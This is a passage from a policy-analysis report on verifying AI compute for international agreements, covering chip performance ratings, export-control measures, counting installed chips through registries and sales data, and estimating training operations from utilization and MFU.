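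To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 GB of weights. That takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100, which reads 3,350 GB per second, and 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, which reads 4,000 GB per second, so the H20 is 19% faster. The arithmetic would take the H100 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

A chip serving many users at once can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so intensity rises with the number of users in the batch. By the roofline formula, the H20 stays ahead until intensity reaches about 88 operations per byte. Above that, the H100 is ahead, and its lead grows to the full factor of 6.7.

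This qualifies a common claim in the export-control debate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* later reported that the H20 had 20% higher peak output and, at small batch sizes, a 25% shorter wait between tokens. Those figures are close to the gap in bandwidth, but they don't hold for a service handling many requests at once.

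Two published tests of DeepSeek's models on eight-chip servers show no sign that the H20 has an advantage in writing tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens read and 22,300 written per second on an H100 server. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, reached 16,500 and 5,700 on an H20 server. The H20 test used prompts twice as long, and the software and setup also differed, so the ratios can't be attributed to the chips alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the H20's arithmetic speed became the limit at large batches. With 32 conversations per chip, extra calculation that had sped up small batches cut output by 18%.

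The roofline is an upper limit, and real chips often fall well short of it. In *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), the simple roofline's predictions differed from measured times on the H100 by 57% for reading and 35–47% for writing. Small fixed delays, which neither arithmetic nor bandwidth figures include, explain much of the error for writing. Liu cites a test from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) in which high-bandwidth chips writing for a single user reached only about 27% of the speed the formula allows.

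The roofline formula can even rank two chips in the wrong order. Nvidia's H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of its L40S, but in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the L40S was faster at generating text in high-precision arithmetic. The job split into too few pieces to occupy all of the H100's processing units. A verifier can therefore use the roofline to rule out impossible claims about output, but needs measurements to estimate how much work a chip did.

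### Memory size, links, software and heat

Comparing the H200 with the H100 is the clearest test of what memory adds. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains that the two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 and 43% more bandwidth. In *Llama 3.3 70B*, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark of both chips on Meta's model of that name, the H200 generated between 79% and 115% more tokens per chip, depending on how quickly each user had to receive them.

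Bandwidth alone can't explain a gap of that size, and the rest probably comes from memory capacity. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB, and the chip also has to store intermediate results for every open conversation. If one H100 holds the whole model, it has 10 GB left for conversations, while an H200 has 71 GB left and can serve a larger batch. The H200's advantage depends on the model. On OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, SemiAnalysis found the H200 only 7% ahead when each user received 90 tokens per second, and 11% ahead at 143.

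Large models run on many chips that exchange intermediate results over **links between chips**. Epoch AI notes that slow links leave chips idle during training, and that Nvidia's NVLink is over ten times faster than the older standard used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has since developed its own faster link. The roofline idea also applies to links. Li and colleagues divide a server's peak rate by its link bandwidth to find how many operations a job must do per byte sent before the links stop limiting its speed.

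US export controls once took account of the links between chips. Allen testified to the House science committee that the October 2022 rules set thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China, has the H100's full arithmetic rate but a link bandwidth of 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s. The two therefore have the same TPP and would perform alike on a job that runs on one chip. In a large cluster the H800 could fall behind, and how far would depend on how much data the job moves between chips. IFP cites an Nvidia result in which H200s used their arithmetic 3.5 times less effectively when a job was spread from 8 chips to 64 over slower links. But that result was for one demanding kind of text generation, and IFP says most training doesn't need such large groups of tightly linked chips.

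Software affects how much of a chip's processing power a job can use. By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H100 has the same rated processing power as the H200, so the 910C should deliver about 76% of an H100's performance. DeepSeek researchers found that it delivered 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Software probably accounts for part of the shortfall, because IFP describes Huawei's as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, particularly in large clusters. Links and memory may also contribute.

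Better software can also raise the output of chips already installed. Zhang and colleagues rewrote one part of the calculation on the H20 to use 8-bit numbers, and that part ran about 70% faster than the 16-bit version. Any rating based on measured output would have gone up, even though the chips were the same.

Heat and power limits most affect jobs that make the fullest use of a chip's arithmetic units. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that an H200 with a 600-watt limit ran light work at a clock speed of about 1.98 GHz but slowed to 1.5–1.6 GHz for the heavy multiplications in prompt reading, a drop of roughly a fifth to a quarter. Writing the response slows much less because its speed is limited by memory, not clock speed. Cooling also affects how fast a chip runs. Li and colleagues correct for heat by dividing measured clock speed by nominal clock speed. They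 report a ratio of about 1 at their site, which combines liquid and air cooling, but caution that the result may not hold elsewhere.

### A unit that combines several measures

In their October 2026 study, Li and colleagues try to combine most of these factors into one number, the D-PIN SCU. Their company, KunlunMeta, promotes this unit, so they have an interest in showing that simpler units fail.

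The study covers a site with ten servers of eight chips each. Two servers hold H20s, one holds AMD MI300Xs and one holds AMD MI308Xs. Two more hold C500s from the Chinese company Muxi, and four hold Huawei Ascend 910Bs.

Li and colleagues rate chips by two methods, with the H100 set to 1 in both. The datasheet method divides each of a chip's specifications by the H100's and then takes a weighted sum: 35% arithmetic, 20% memory size, 25% memory bandwidth, 15% link speed and 5% energy efficiency. For the MI300X this gives

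0.35 × 1.32 + 0.20 × 2.40 + 0.25 × 1.58 + 0.15 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 1.23 ≈ 1.55

The calibration method instead uses the company's internal benchmarks, weighted by the work its platform actually runs.

| Chip | Rating from datasheet | Rating from measurement | Datasheet relative to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
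| Muxi C500 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

The datasheet formula rates the MI300X 74.2% higher than the company's tests do, and the Ascend 910B 31.1% lower. These percentages use the measured rating as the base. With the datasheet rating as the base, the tests rate the MI300X 43% lower and the 910B 45% higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that datasheets can't show how much compute a chip will deliver. Other evidence makes this plausible, but their table supports it less than the large percentages suggest. They haven't published the benchmark records, and they say outsiders can't reproduce the measured ratings. The five weights are starting values based on industry experience, and the company hasn't calibrated them yet. Memory size accounts for 0.48 of the MI300X's 1.55, but a job that fits in 80 GB may gain little from the other 112 GB. Some of the gap could therefore come from the weights rather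 than the chip.

The Ascend result, which exceeded the chip's specifications, is also surprising because DeepSeek found that the newer 910C fell short of its own. Six of the site's ten servers use the two Chinese models that exceeded their datasheet figures in the company's tests, so an independent check of those models would be especially useful.

Across the whole site, the gaps between measured and datasheet figures partly cancel. The company puts its capacity at 59.5 units, using the datasheet formula for the H20 and MI308X because it has no measurements for them. Using that formula for every chip gives about 54.4 units, only 9% less. But if a verifier counted 16-bit arithmetic alone, the same 80 chips would come to about 31 H100s. The total therefore depends far more on whether memory and links are counted than on whether they are measured.

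### How an earlier export measure failed

US regulators had a similar problem with supercomputers. For more than a decade, they rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In April 2006 they replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), after the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to the change.

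The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) identified several problems with CTP. It counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had become very good at because they were useful for sound and video. These operations did little for scientific work, so counting them overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at a time. The government considered these machines more important for national security than clusters of ordinary processors, but CTP could give the two similar ratings. Its rules for adding up processors were also complicated, with no benefit to security.

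APP is the peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. When the control threshold was 0.75 weighted TFLOP/s, a vector machine reached it at a peak of about 0.83 TFLOP/s and any other machine at 2.5 TFLOP/s. The government based the weights on benchmarks and a study of applications, and called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation.

The bureau also considered proposals to simply count processors or to use a formula that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

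The parallel with TPP is close but imperfect, because AI models now do most of their work with short numbers, which were a distraction in 2006. A measure for AI chips therefore has good reason to count them. A milder form of the problem remains when a chip has a very fast 4-bit mode that few jobs use, and IFP argues that TPP can mislead across chip generations for this reason. APP also shows that a regulator can keep a peak rate and adjust it for measured performance, but the regulator must then decide which class each machine belongs to and revise the weights when designs change.

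### One rating or several

A single peak rating has strong practical advantages. Anyone with the datasheet can calculate it, so two governments that distrust each other can get the same answer without exchanging chips or software. It doesn't change when someone writes better code. It is also an upper bound, which is useful for limiting total operations, because slow memory, poor links and heat can only reduce the number of operations a chip performs. The H20 generates text quickly, but it still can't exceed 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

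A chip's peak rating is a better guide to how much work it does in training than in other uses. Epoch AI says its H100-equivalents are approximate and most accurate for training, because arithmetic usually limits training more than bandwidth does.

Manufacturers can design around a limit based on a single number. AMD's MI308X has 18% of the MI300X's arithmetic rate but the same memory and bandwidth, and Nvidia made a similar trade-off with the H20. A limit based only on TPP would let a party hold more than six H20s in place of one H100, giving it about eight times the memory bandwidth. This is a serious gap if the agreement is meant to limit how many AI agents a party can run.

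Measured ratings for each type of work would close it more accurately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, compared five unnamed chips with the H100 on long prompts and short answers. One reached 81% of the H100's speed at reading and 210% at writing. Another reached 25% and 3.5%. Two more changed places: one had 57% of the H100's reading speed and 39% of its writing speed, while the other had 42% and 56%. No single number can put those two in the right order for both jobs. (The tests used two different models, so the comparison between chips is only approximate.)

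Somebody has to run the tests, and everybody has to accept them. The H200's lead over the H100 ranged from 7% to 115% across two models, so the choice of models largely determines the rating. Li and colleagues suggest calibrating against public results such as those from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That would be more open than a company's private tests, but manufacturers tune their systems to do well on public benchmarks, while a party to an AI agreement would want its chips to score badly. A prover could submit untuned software for the test and use better software afterwards. The verifier would therefore have to do its own tuning and repeat it as software improved.

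A reasonable compromise is to publish two ratings, peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and set a limit on each. The table gives both relative to the H100, using 16-bit rates.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| MI308X | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Ascend 910B | about 0.4 | about 0.48 |

Neither column requires a benchmark, and a manufacturer couldn't escape both limits by cutting only one specification. Regulators' 2006 objection about confidential data has also weakened, since Nvidia and AMD now publish memory bandwidth, though Huawei's 910B remains an exception. Link speed is harder to include because it depends on how the owner connects the chips, which an inspector would have to check on site.

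## How do verified chips add up to installed capacity?

With a weight for every model of chip, a verifier can total the capacity of a site, a company or a country:

installed capacity = *n*₁ × *w*₁ + *n*₂ × *w*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of chips of one model in place, *w* is that model's weight, and the sum runs over all models. For example, 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s come to 1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 2.5 = 3,500 H100e. A verifier who also wants to limit memory bandwidth can repeat the sum with bandwidth weights.

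The parties can agree beforehand on a weight for each chip model. Most of the error then comes from miscounting chips or assigning them to the wrong model.

### Errors in the counts

Misidentifying a chip's model can distort a capacity estimate more than miscounting chips. Recording 10,000 H20s as H100s overstates capacity by 8,500 H100e without changing the chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how fast Google had moved to newer TPUs. According to its *Changelog*, this raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%. For chips that pass a location check, the manufacturer's key records guard against misidentifying the model.

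The parties also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains that Huang was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and that each Blackwell package contains two. The weight of 2.5 is for a package, so a verifier who applied it to all 6 million dies would get 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million.

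Chips are easily counted twice when one company owns them and another uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. If both companies declared those chips, the total would include them twice. Epoch AI avoids this by assigning rented chips to the cloud company that provides them.

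Chips also move between counts. If inspectors visit one site in March and another in May, chips that move from the first to the second in April appear in both counts, and chips that move the other way appear in neither. Challenging every key on the same day solves this, because a chip can answer from only one place unless someone has copied its key. The registry will also show one chip too many if a new chip replaces a broken one and nobody removes the old key.

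Counting only the chips that answer a challenge can understate capacity, because it misses spares on a shelf that a technician could soon have working. It can also overstate capacity, because a chip with faulty memory may still answer. An agreement has to say whether spares count, and including them is safer for a cap on capacity.

A site may also lack the electricity to run all its chips. Epoch AI lists a maximum draw of 1,400 watts for the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), so 100,000 of them need 140 MW. The whole data centre needs roughly twice that, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. If the grid connection supplies only 200 MW, about 71,000 of the chips can run at full power at once, and the site can use about 180,000 of its 250,000 H100e. The rest is still installed capacity, but a verifier should list it separately, since it could become usable as soon as the site gets more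 power.

### Chips sold but not yet installed

The largest gap between sales records and installed capacity comes from growth. If the stock of chips multiplies by *g* each year and a chip takes *L* years to get from sale to operation, then

share of sold chips in operation = *g*^(−*L*)

If the stock of chips triples each year, 76% of all chips ever sold are in operation when installation takes three months, and 58% when it takes six. Epoch AI gets similar results from its quarterly data. It estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and about 12 million if it took two.

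The delay between a chip's sale and its installation is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took weeks. The full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before the cloud company receives them. Location checks avoid this uncertainty, because only an installed chip can respond to a challenge.

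Retirements matter much less while the stock is growing this fast. Epoch AI puts a chip's likely life at three to six years and does not subtract retirements. In its sales data from January 2026, chips sold in 2022 make up about 4% of all chips but less than 2% of total H100e, so the total would barely change even if owners had scrapped them all. If an agreement stopped new production, however, failures and retirements would steadily reduce capacity, and a registry that never removed old chips would overstate it more each year.

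### What financial reports reveal

Nobody has to touch a chip to make a rough estimate of the world's capacity. Epoch AI builds one from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the revenue Nvidia reports from computing hardware for data centres, which excludes most networking equipment, and remove the few per cent that come from software and cloud services.
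2. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia tells investors about each generation.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get a number of chips.

Prices are the weak point, because buyers rarely disclose them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s outside China. At $30,000 each, that is 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it is 5 million.

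Huang's disclosures offer a partial check on the model. Through October 2025, the model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s, against the 4 million Huang stated, and 2.54 million Blackwells, against his 3 million. If Huang's figures are right, the true total would be about 0.9 million H100e higher than the model's, because the model undercounts Blackwells, each of which counts 2.5 times as much as an H100 or H200. The correction may be smaller, since Huang's numbers are round and some of the extra Blackwells could be weaker versions.

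There is less evidence for other makers. For Google, Epoch AI starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and estimates a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside estimates and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally. The Amazon estimate is the least certain. When Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a reduction of over 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI also compares its chip counts with the world's supply of wafers, packaging and memory, following its *Methodology* for chip components. This comparison can expose an impossible total, such as more chips than the available memory allows.

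Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals where it can, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval is narrower for B300 sales, at 461,000 to 638,000, and wider for Google's newest TPU, at 24,000 to 78,000. Amazon's chips have no interval because Epoch AI has no statistical model for them. Adding up many quarters cancels some of the error, but a wrong assumption about a maker's prices biases every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

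The data also show how much a chip count can differ from a capacity total. The table adds up Epoch AI's figures as of January 2026, which include only part of the last quarter of 2025 and predate the Trainium2 correction.

| Group | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in the data | 20.7 million | 18.1 million |
| Nvidia's Blackwell generation | 2.5 million (12%) | 6.4 million (35%) |
| Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's models for China | 3.0 million (14%) | 1.1 million (6%) |

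According to Tech Times, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't attest chips older than Blackwell. Based on the Blackwell row, a location registry built on it could have covered at most an eighth of the world's AI chips, but that eighth held over a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage will grow as newer chips replace older ones.

The world total has risen quickly since then, though estimates of the pace depend on the period. Epoch AI first found that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT. Li's November estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year. Multiplying the 16 million H100e sold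 by September 2025 by 2.6 would give about 42 million a year later. This is only an extrapolation, but recent shipments make it believable. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Sales figures show little about who owns the chips. To estimate how Nvidia's chips are divided among owners, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It takes each company's share from analysts' estimates and checks it against the company's capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing investment. This seemed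 unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, roughly 5 million H100e. This concentration would help a verifier, because the accounts of five companies cover most of the world's capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, used Epoch AI's data to examine how much capacity remains unaccounted for. In July 2026, their paper *How to Catch a GPU* reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips", or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had placed only 15% of the 20.2 million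 in identified facilities.

These units are almost certainly H100e rather than physical chips. The models made for China come to 3.0 million chips, or 1.09 million H100e, and only the second number is near the Chinese figure of 1.12 million. The world total of 20.2 million also matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, but this doesn't rule out physical chips, because the two measures happen to be close worldwide. The unit matters for the conclusion that roughly a million units may be unaccounted for. A million H100e could be 400,000 Blackwells or more than 6 million H20s, and the H20s would be far harder to hide.

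Epoch AI assigned each company a share of Nvidia's sales rather than tracing individual chips to Microsoft or Meta. If it lowered Microsoft's share from 21% to 19%, its estimate would reassign about a tenth of Microsoft's Nvidia chips to other owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and does not give the country where each company's chips are located. That may not be the company's home country, because American cloud companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. A smuggled chip leaves the world total unchanged but makes two national totals wrong. Financial data are therefore least reliable for national totals, which an agreement between countries would need.

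The 15% is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July Epoch AI's list had grown to more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed compute. Some of those sites were still under construction, so dividing 12 million by 27% would not give a reliable world total.

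### A worked national total

A hypothetical country has three groups of chips. A verifier has checked the keys of 700,000 new chips, each worth 2.5 H100e. The country also has between 200,000 and 400,000 older chips that cannot take part in a location check. Nobody knows the mix of models, so their average weight could be from 0.3 H100e (all A100s) to 1.0 H100e (all H100s). The verifier also can't rule out up to 50,000 undetected new chips, each worth 2.5 H100e.

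| Group | Lowest (H100e) | Highest (H100e) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified new chips | 1,750,000 | 1,750,000 | 0 |
| Older chips | 60,000 | 400,000 | 340,000 |
| Undetected new chips | 0 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Total | 1,810,000 | 2,275,000 | 465,000 |

The older chips supply at most 19% of the capacity but 73% of the uncertainty. The verifier can reduce that uncertainty more by identifying the chips' models than by counting the chips. Knowing only that the count is 300,000 would reduce the older chips' spread from 340,000 to 210,000 H100e, while knowing only that their average weight is 0.65 would reduce it to 130,000.

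Identifying the models probably takes less work, too. A random sample of 400 chips would establish the average weight to within about 0.035, whatever the mix of models. But the owners would have to let inspectors choose from all the older chips. If the owners could steer inspectors towards rooms full of A100s, the sample would make the country's capacity look smaller than it is.

The location registry's main contribution is the zero spread in the first row. Without the registry, the verifier would have to estimate the number of new chips from sales. Even if that estimate were accurate to within 15% either way, about as accurate as Epoch AI's for the B300, it would add a spread of 525,000 H100e, more than the other two groups' spreads combined. The registry therefore cuts the total spread from 990,000 to 465,000 H100e.

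The registry cannot cover the older chips because they have no suitable keys. Koopmanschap and Barten leave chips without built-in security out of their analysis and consider it an open question whether checks from outside the chip could cover them all. In the example, the verifier would need import records and inspections for these chips.

A registry can narrow the third group only with the manufacturers' help. If they have made 3 million chips of the new model and 2.9 million answer challenges around the world, 100,000 are missing, and the country can't be hiding more than that. Many of the missing chips would be in warehouses, kept as spares or broken, and the verifier would have to account for those to lower the limit to 50,000 or below. Every country with such chips would also have to take part, because the verifier can't tell a chip in a country outside the registry from a hidden one.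 Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking production is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Tracking would cover future chips, but for those sold before it began, the limit would be only as reliable as the manufacturers' sales records.

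## How is installed capacity turned into compute used?

Installed capacity is a rate, while many limits on AI development concern an amount of work. To convert one into the other, a verifier needs a length of time and the chips' utilization, meaning the average share of peak speed that they reached:

operations = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

At full utilization, the imaginary party's 10,000 chips would reach the monthly ceiling of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Actual utilization can be around 40% in a well-run training job and a few per cent on a chip that is mostly idle between customers' requests.

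### Where the capacity goes

Installed capacity is lost in stages. Some chips have no power, some are broken, some have no job, and those with a job may still be waiting for data. The table breaks down the party's overall utilization of 24%. The shares are assumptions chosen to match the earlier figures of 60% active time and 40% of peak speed while active.

| Stage | Share that remains | Equivalent number of chips at full speed |
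|---|---|---|
| Installed | | 10,000 |
| Powered | 95% | 9,500 |
| Healthy | 97% | 9,215 |
| Allocated to a job | 93% | 8,570 |
| Active | 70% | 6,000 |
| Doing productive arithmetic | 40% of peak | 2,400 |

Small errors compound along the chain. A verifier who overestimated each of the five shares by 5% would overestimate the total by 28%.

**Power.** The available figures for this stage are model estimates, not meter readings. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was running, with a 90% interval of 55% to 88%. Its estimate for Meta is 74%. Both estimates count chips that were sold but not yet installed as not running. Among installed chips, the share not running should be much smaller, unless the site is short of electricity.

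**Health.** In a large training job, one broken chip can stop thousands of healthy ones because they all exchange results at every step. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 405B lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta traced most of them to hardware, but the job still spent over 90% of its time on useful training because the software could restart quickly from a saved copy. The time lost therefore depends on how quickly the software recovers as well as how often chips fail.

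The best recent evidence on how much installed capacity is allocated to jobs comes from a shared cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records covering 155,410 GPUs and jobs from 81 departments. High-priority jobs were allocated 68% of the cluster's capacity. Alibaba raised the allocated share to 93% by letting cheaper "spot" jobs use the spare chips until a high-priority job needed them. For Nvidia's H800 chips, the share rose from 55% to 87%.

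Some chips are idle because departments reserve extra GPUs for busy hours, breakdowns and sales events, and leave them unused at night. A cluster may also have many idle chips but little room for another big training run, because a large job may need all its GPUs on one network switch and the free ones may be scattered across many. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the cluster could accept 15 jobs of 256 H20s each if the chips could be anywhere, but only 4 if each job had to stay on one switch.

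**Activity.** A chip that has been assigned a job can still be almost idle. SM utilization measures how busy a GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), are. In Alibaba's online services, which answer requests as users make them, median SM utilization was 6%. It was 26% for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, about 10% for models that predict clicks and about 3% for BERT, an older language model. Training jobs had the highest utilization and kept their chips busy around the clock.

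*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found a similar pattern in a university cluster. In several months of monitoring data from 319 GPUs, half of all jobs averaged below 5% SM utilization.

These medians give each job or task equal weight, so a ten-minute test can count as much as a month of training on hundreds of chips. Average utilization per chip-hour could be considerably higher. Alibaba's records also leave out the training of its largest models, which usually happens on separate clusters. It would be a mistake to apply the 6% figure to a frontier AI company, but it shows that a verifier could greatly overestimate use by treating every allocated chip as busy.

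SM utilization also overstates how much arithmetic a chip does, because a processing unit can count as busy while it waits for memory. This often happens when a model generates text. Engineers use a different ratio to measure the arithmetic.

### Model and hardware FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) compares the operations a model needs in principle with the most the chips could have done:

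MFU = operations the model needs / (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) has the same denominator, but its numerator counts every operation the chips executed. The two differ mainly because of recomputation.

Training on a piece of text has two parts. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes predictions, which takes about 2 operations per token for each parameter (a number the model learns during training). In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to improve the predictions, which takes about 4 more operations, for a total of about 6.

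The backward pass needs the intermediate results from the forward pass, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. The software can discard many of them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6 operations to 8. HFU is then a third higher than MFU, so a run with 39% MFU would have 52% HFU. Most developers repeat only part of the work. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model, which introduced MFU, gave an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8%, a ratio of 1.25.

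A limit on operations has to specify whether it counts the operations a model needs or all the operations the chips execute. If a model needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations, full recomputation brings the number executed to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ only if repeated operations count. Excluding them seems fairer, since recomputation saves memory and doesn't improve the model. But a counter inside the chip would record every operation, so the verifier would have to know how many the software had repeated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses duplicated operations as a problem for compute accounting, which compares the compute a site used with the amount its declared jobs account for.

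*Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another Alibaba project, software for training Qwen models on 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs. The software reached 39% MFU on a trillion-parameter model. Across five workloads, it raised throughput by 20% to 33% over Alibaba's previous software. If the trillion-parameter model gained a similar amount, its MFU was previously about 29% to 33%. The chips were the same, so a verifier who relied on a utilization figure from before the software changed could underestimate a month's work by a quarter.

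### Checking one training run from two sides

A verifier can estimate a run's operations without knowing anything about the chips:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. It leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which usually adds little unless the texts are very long.

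Few developers publish enough information to apply both formulas to the same run. DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
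|---|---|---|
| Operations the model needed | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Most the chips could do at 16 bits | 2.664 million × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Most the chips could do at 8 bits | twice as much | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MFU against the 16-bit peak | 3.3 / 9.5 | 35% |
| MFU against the 8-bit peak | 3.3 / 19 | 17% |

DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and kept some sensitive parts at higher precision, so neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is quite the right comparison. The 35% looks ordinary for 16-bit training, but the chips were running in a mode that could in theory go twice as fast. An MFU figure without a number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two.

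The comparison exposes gross errors, such as counting all 671 billion parameters, which would give an impossible MFU of over 600%. Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret. If DeepSeek had hidden a second run, a fifth as large as the first, in the same chip-hours, the true MFU would have been 42% instead of 35%, and other developers have reported similar figures. Estimating the best MFU a given job could reach is an open problem in verification, according to Baker and colleagues. Until somebody solves it, a prover can hide work by claiming to be less efficient than it is.

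Another mistake is to apply a reported MFU to all of a run's chip-hours, as Llama 3 405B shows. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on how it arranged the job. With 405 billion parameters, all active, and 15.6 trillion tokens, the model needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at the 16-bit peak. The ratio is 35%, below Meta's reported range. This is probably because Meta measured MFU while the job was running well, whereas the chip-hours include restarts and perhaps other work. A verifier who assumed 40% of peak for all the chip-hours would overestimate the run's compute by about 16%. Conversely, if a utilization figure already includes lost time, subtracting that time again makes the estimate too low.

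Both formulas work best for the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. They work less well for reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, in which the model writes many answers and the software then adjusts it according to how well they scored. Writing takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from the result takes another 6. Chips also reach a much smaller share of their peak speed while writing. A chip that writes at 5% of its peak performs a seventh as many operations in an hour as one that trains at 35%. To convert chip-hours into operations, the verifier would have to know how the hours were divided between writing and learning.

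### The European Union's method

The EU's AI Act already requires this kind of estimate. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

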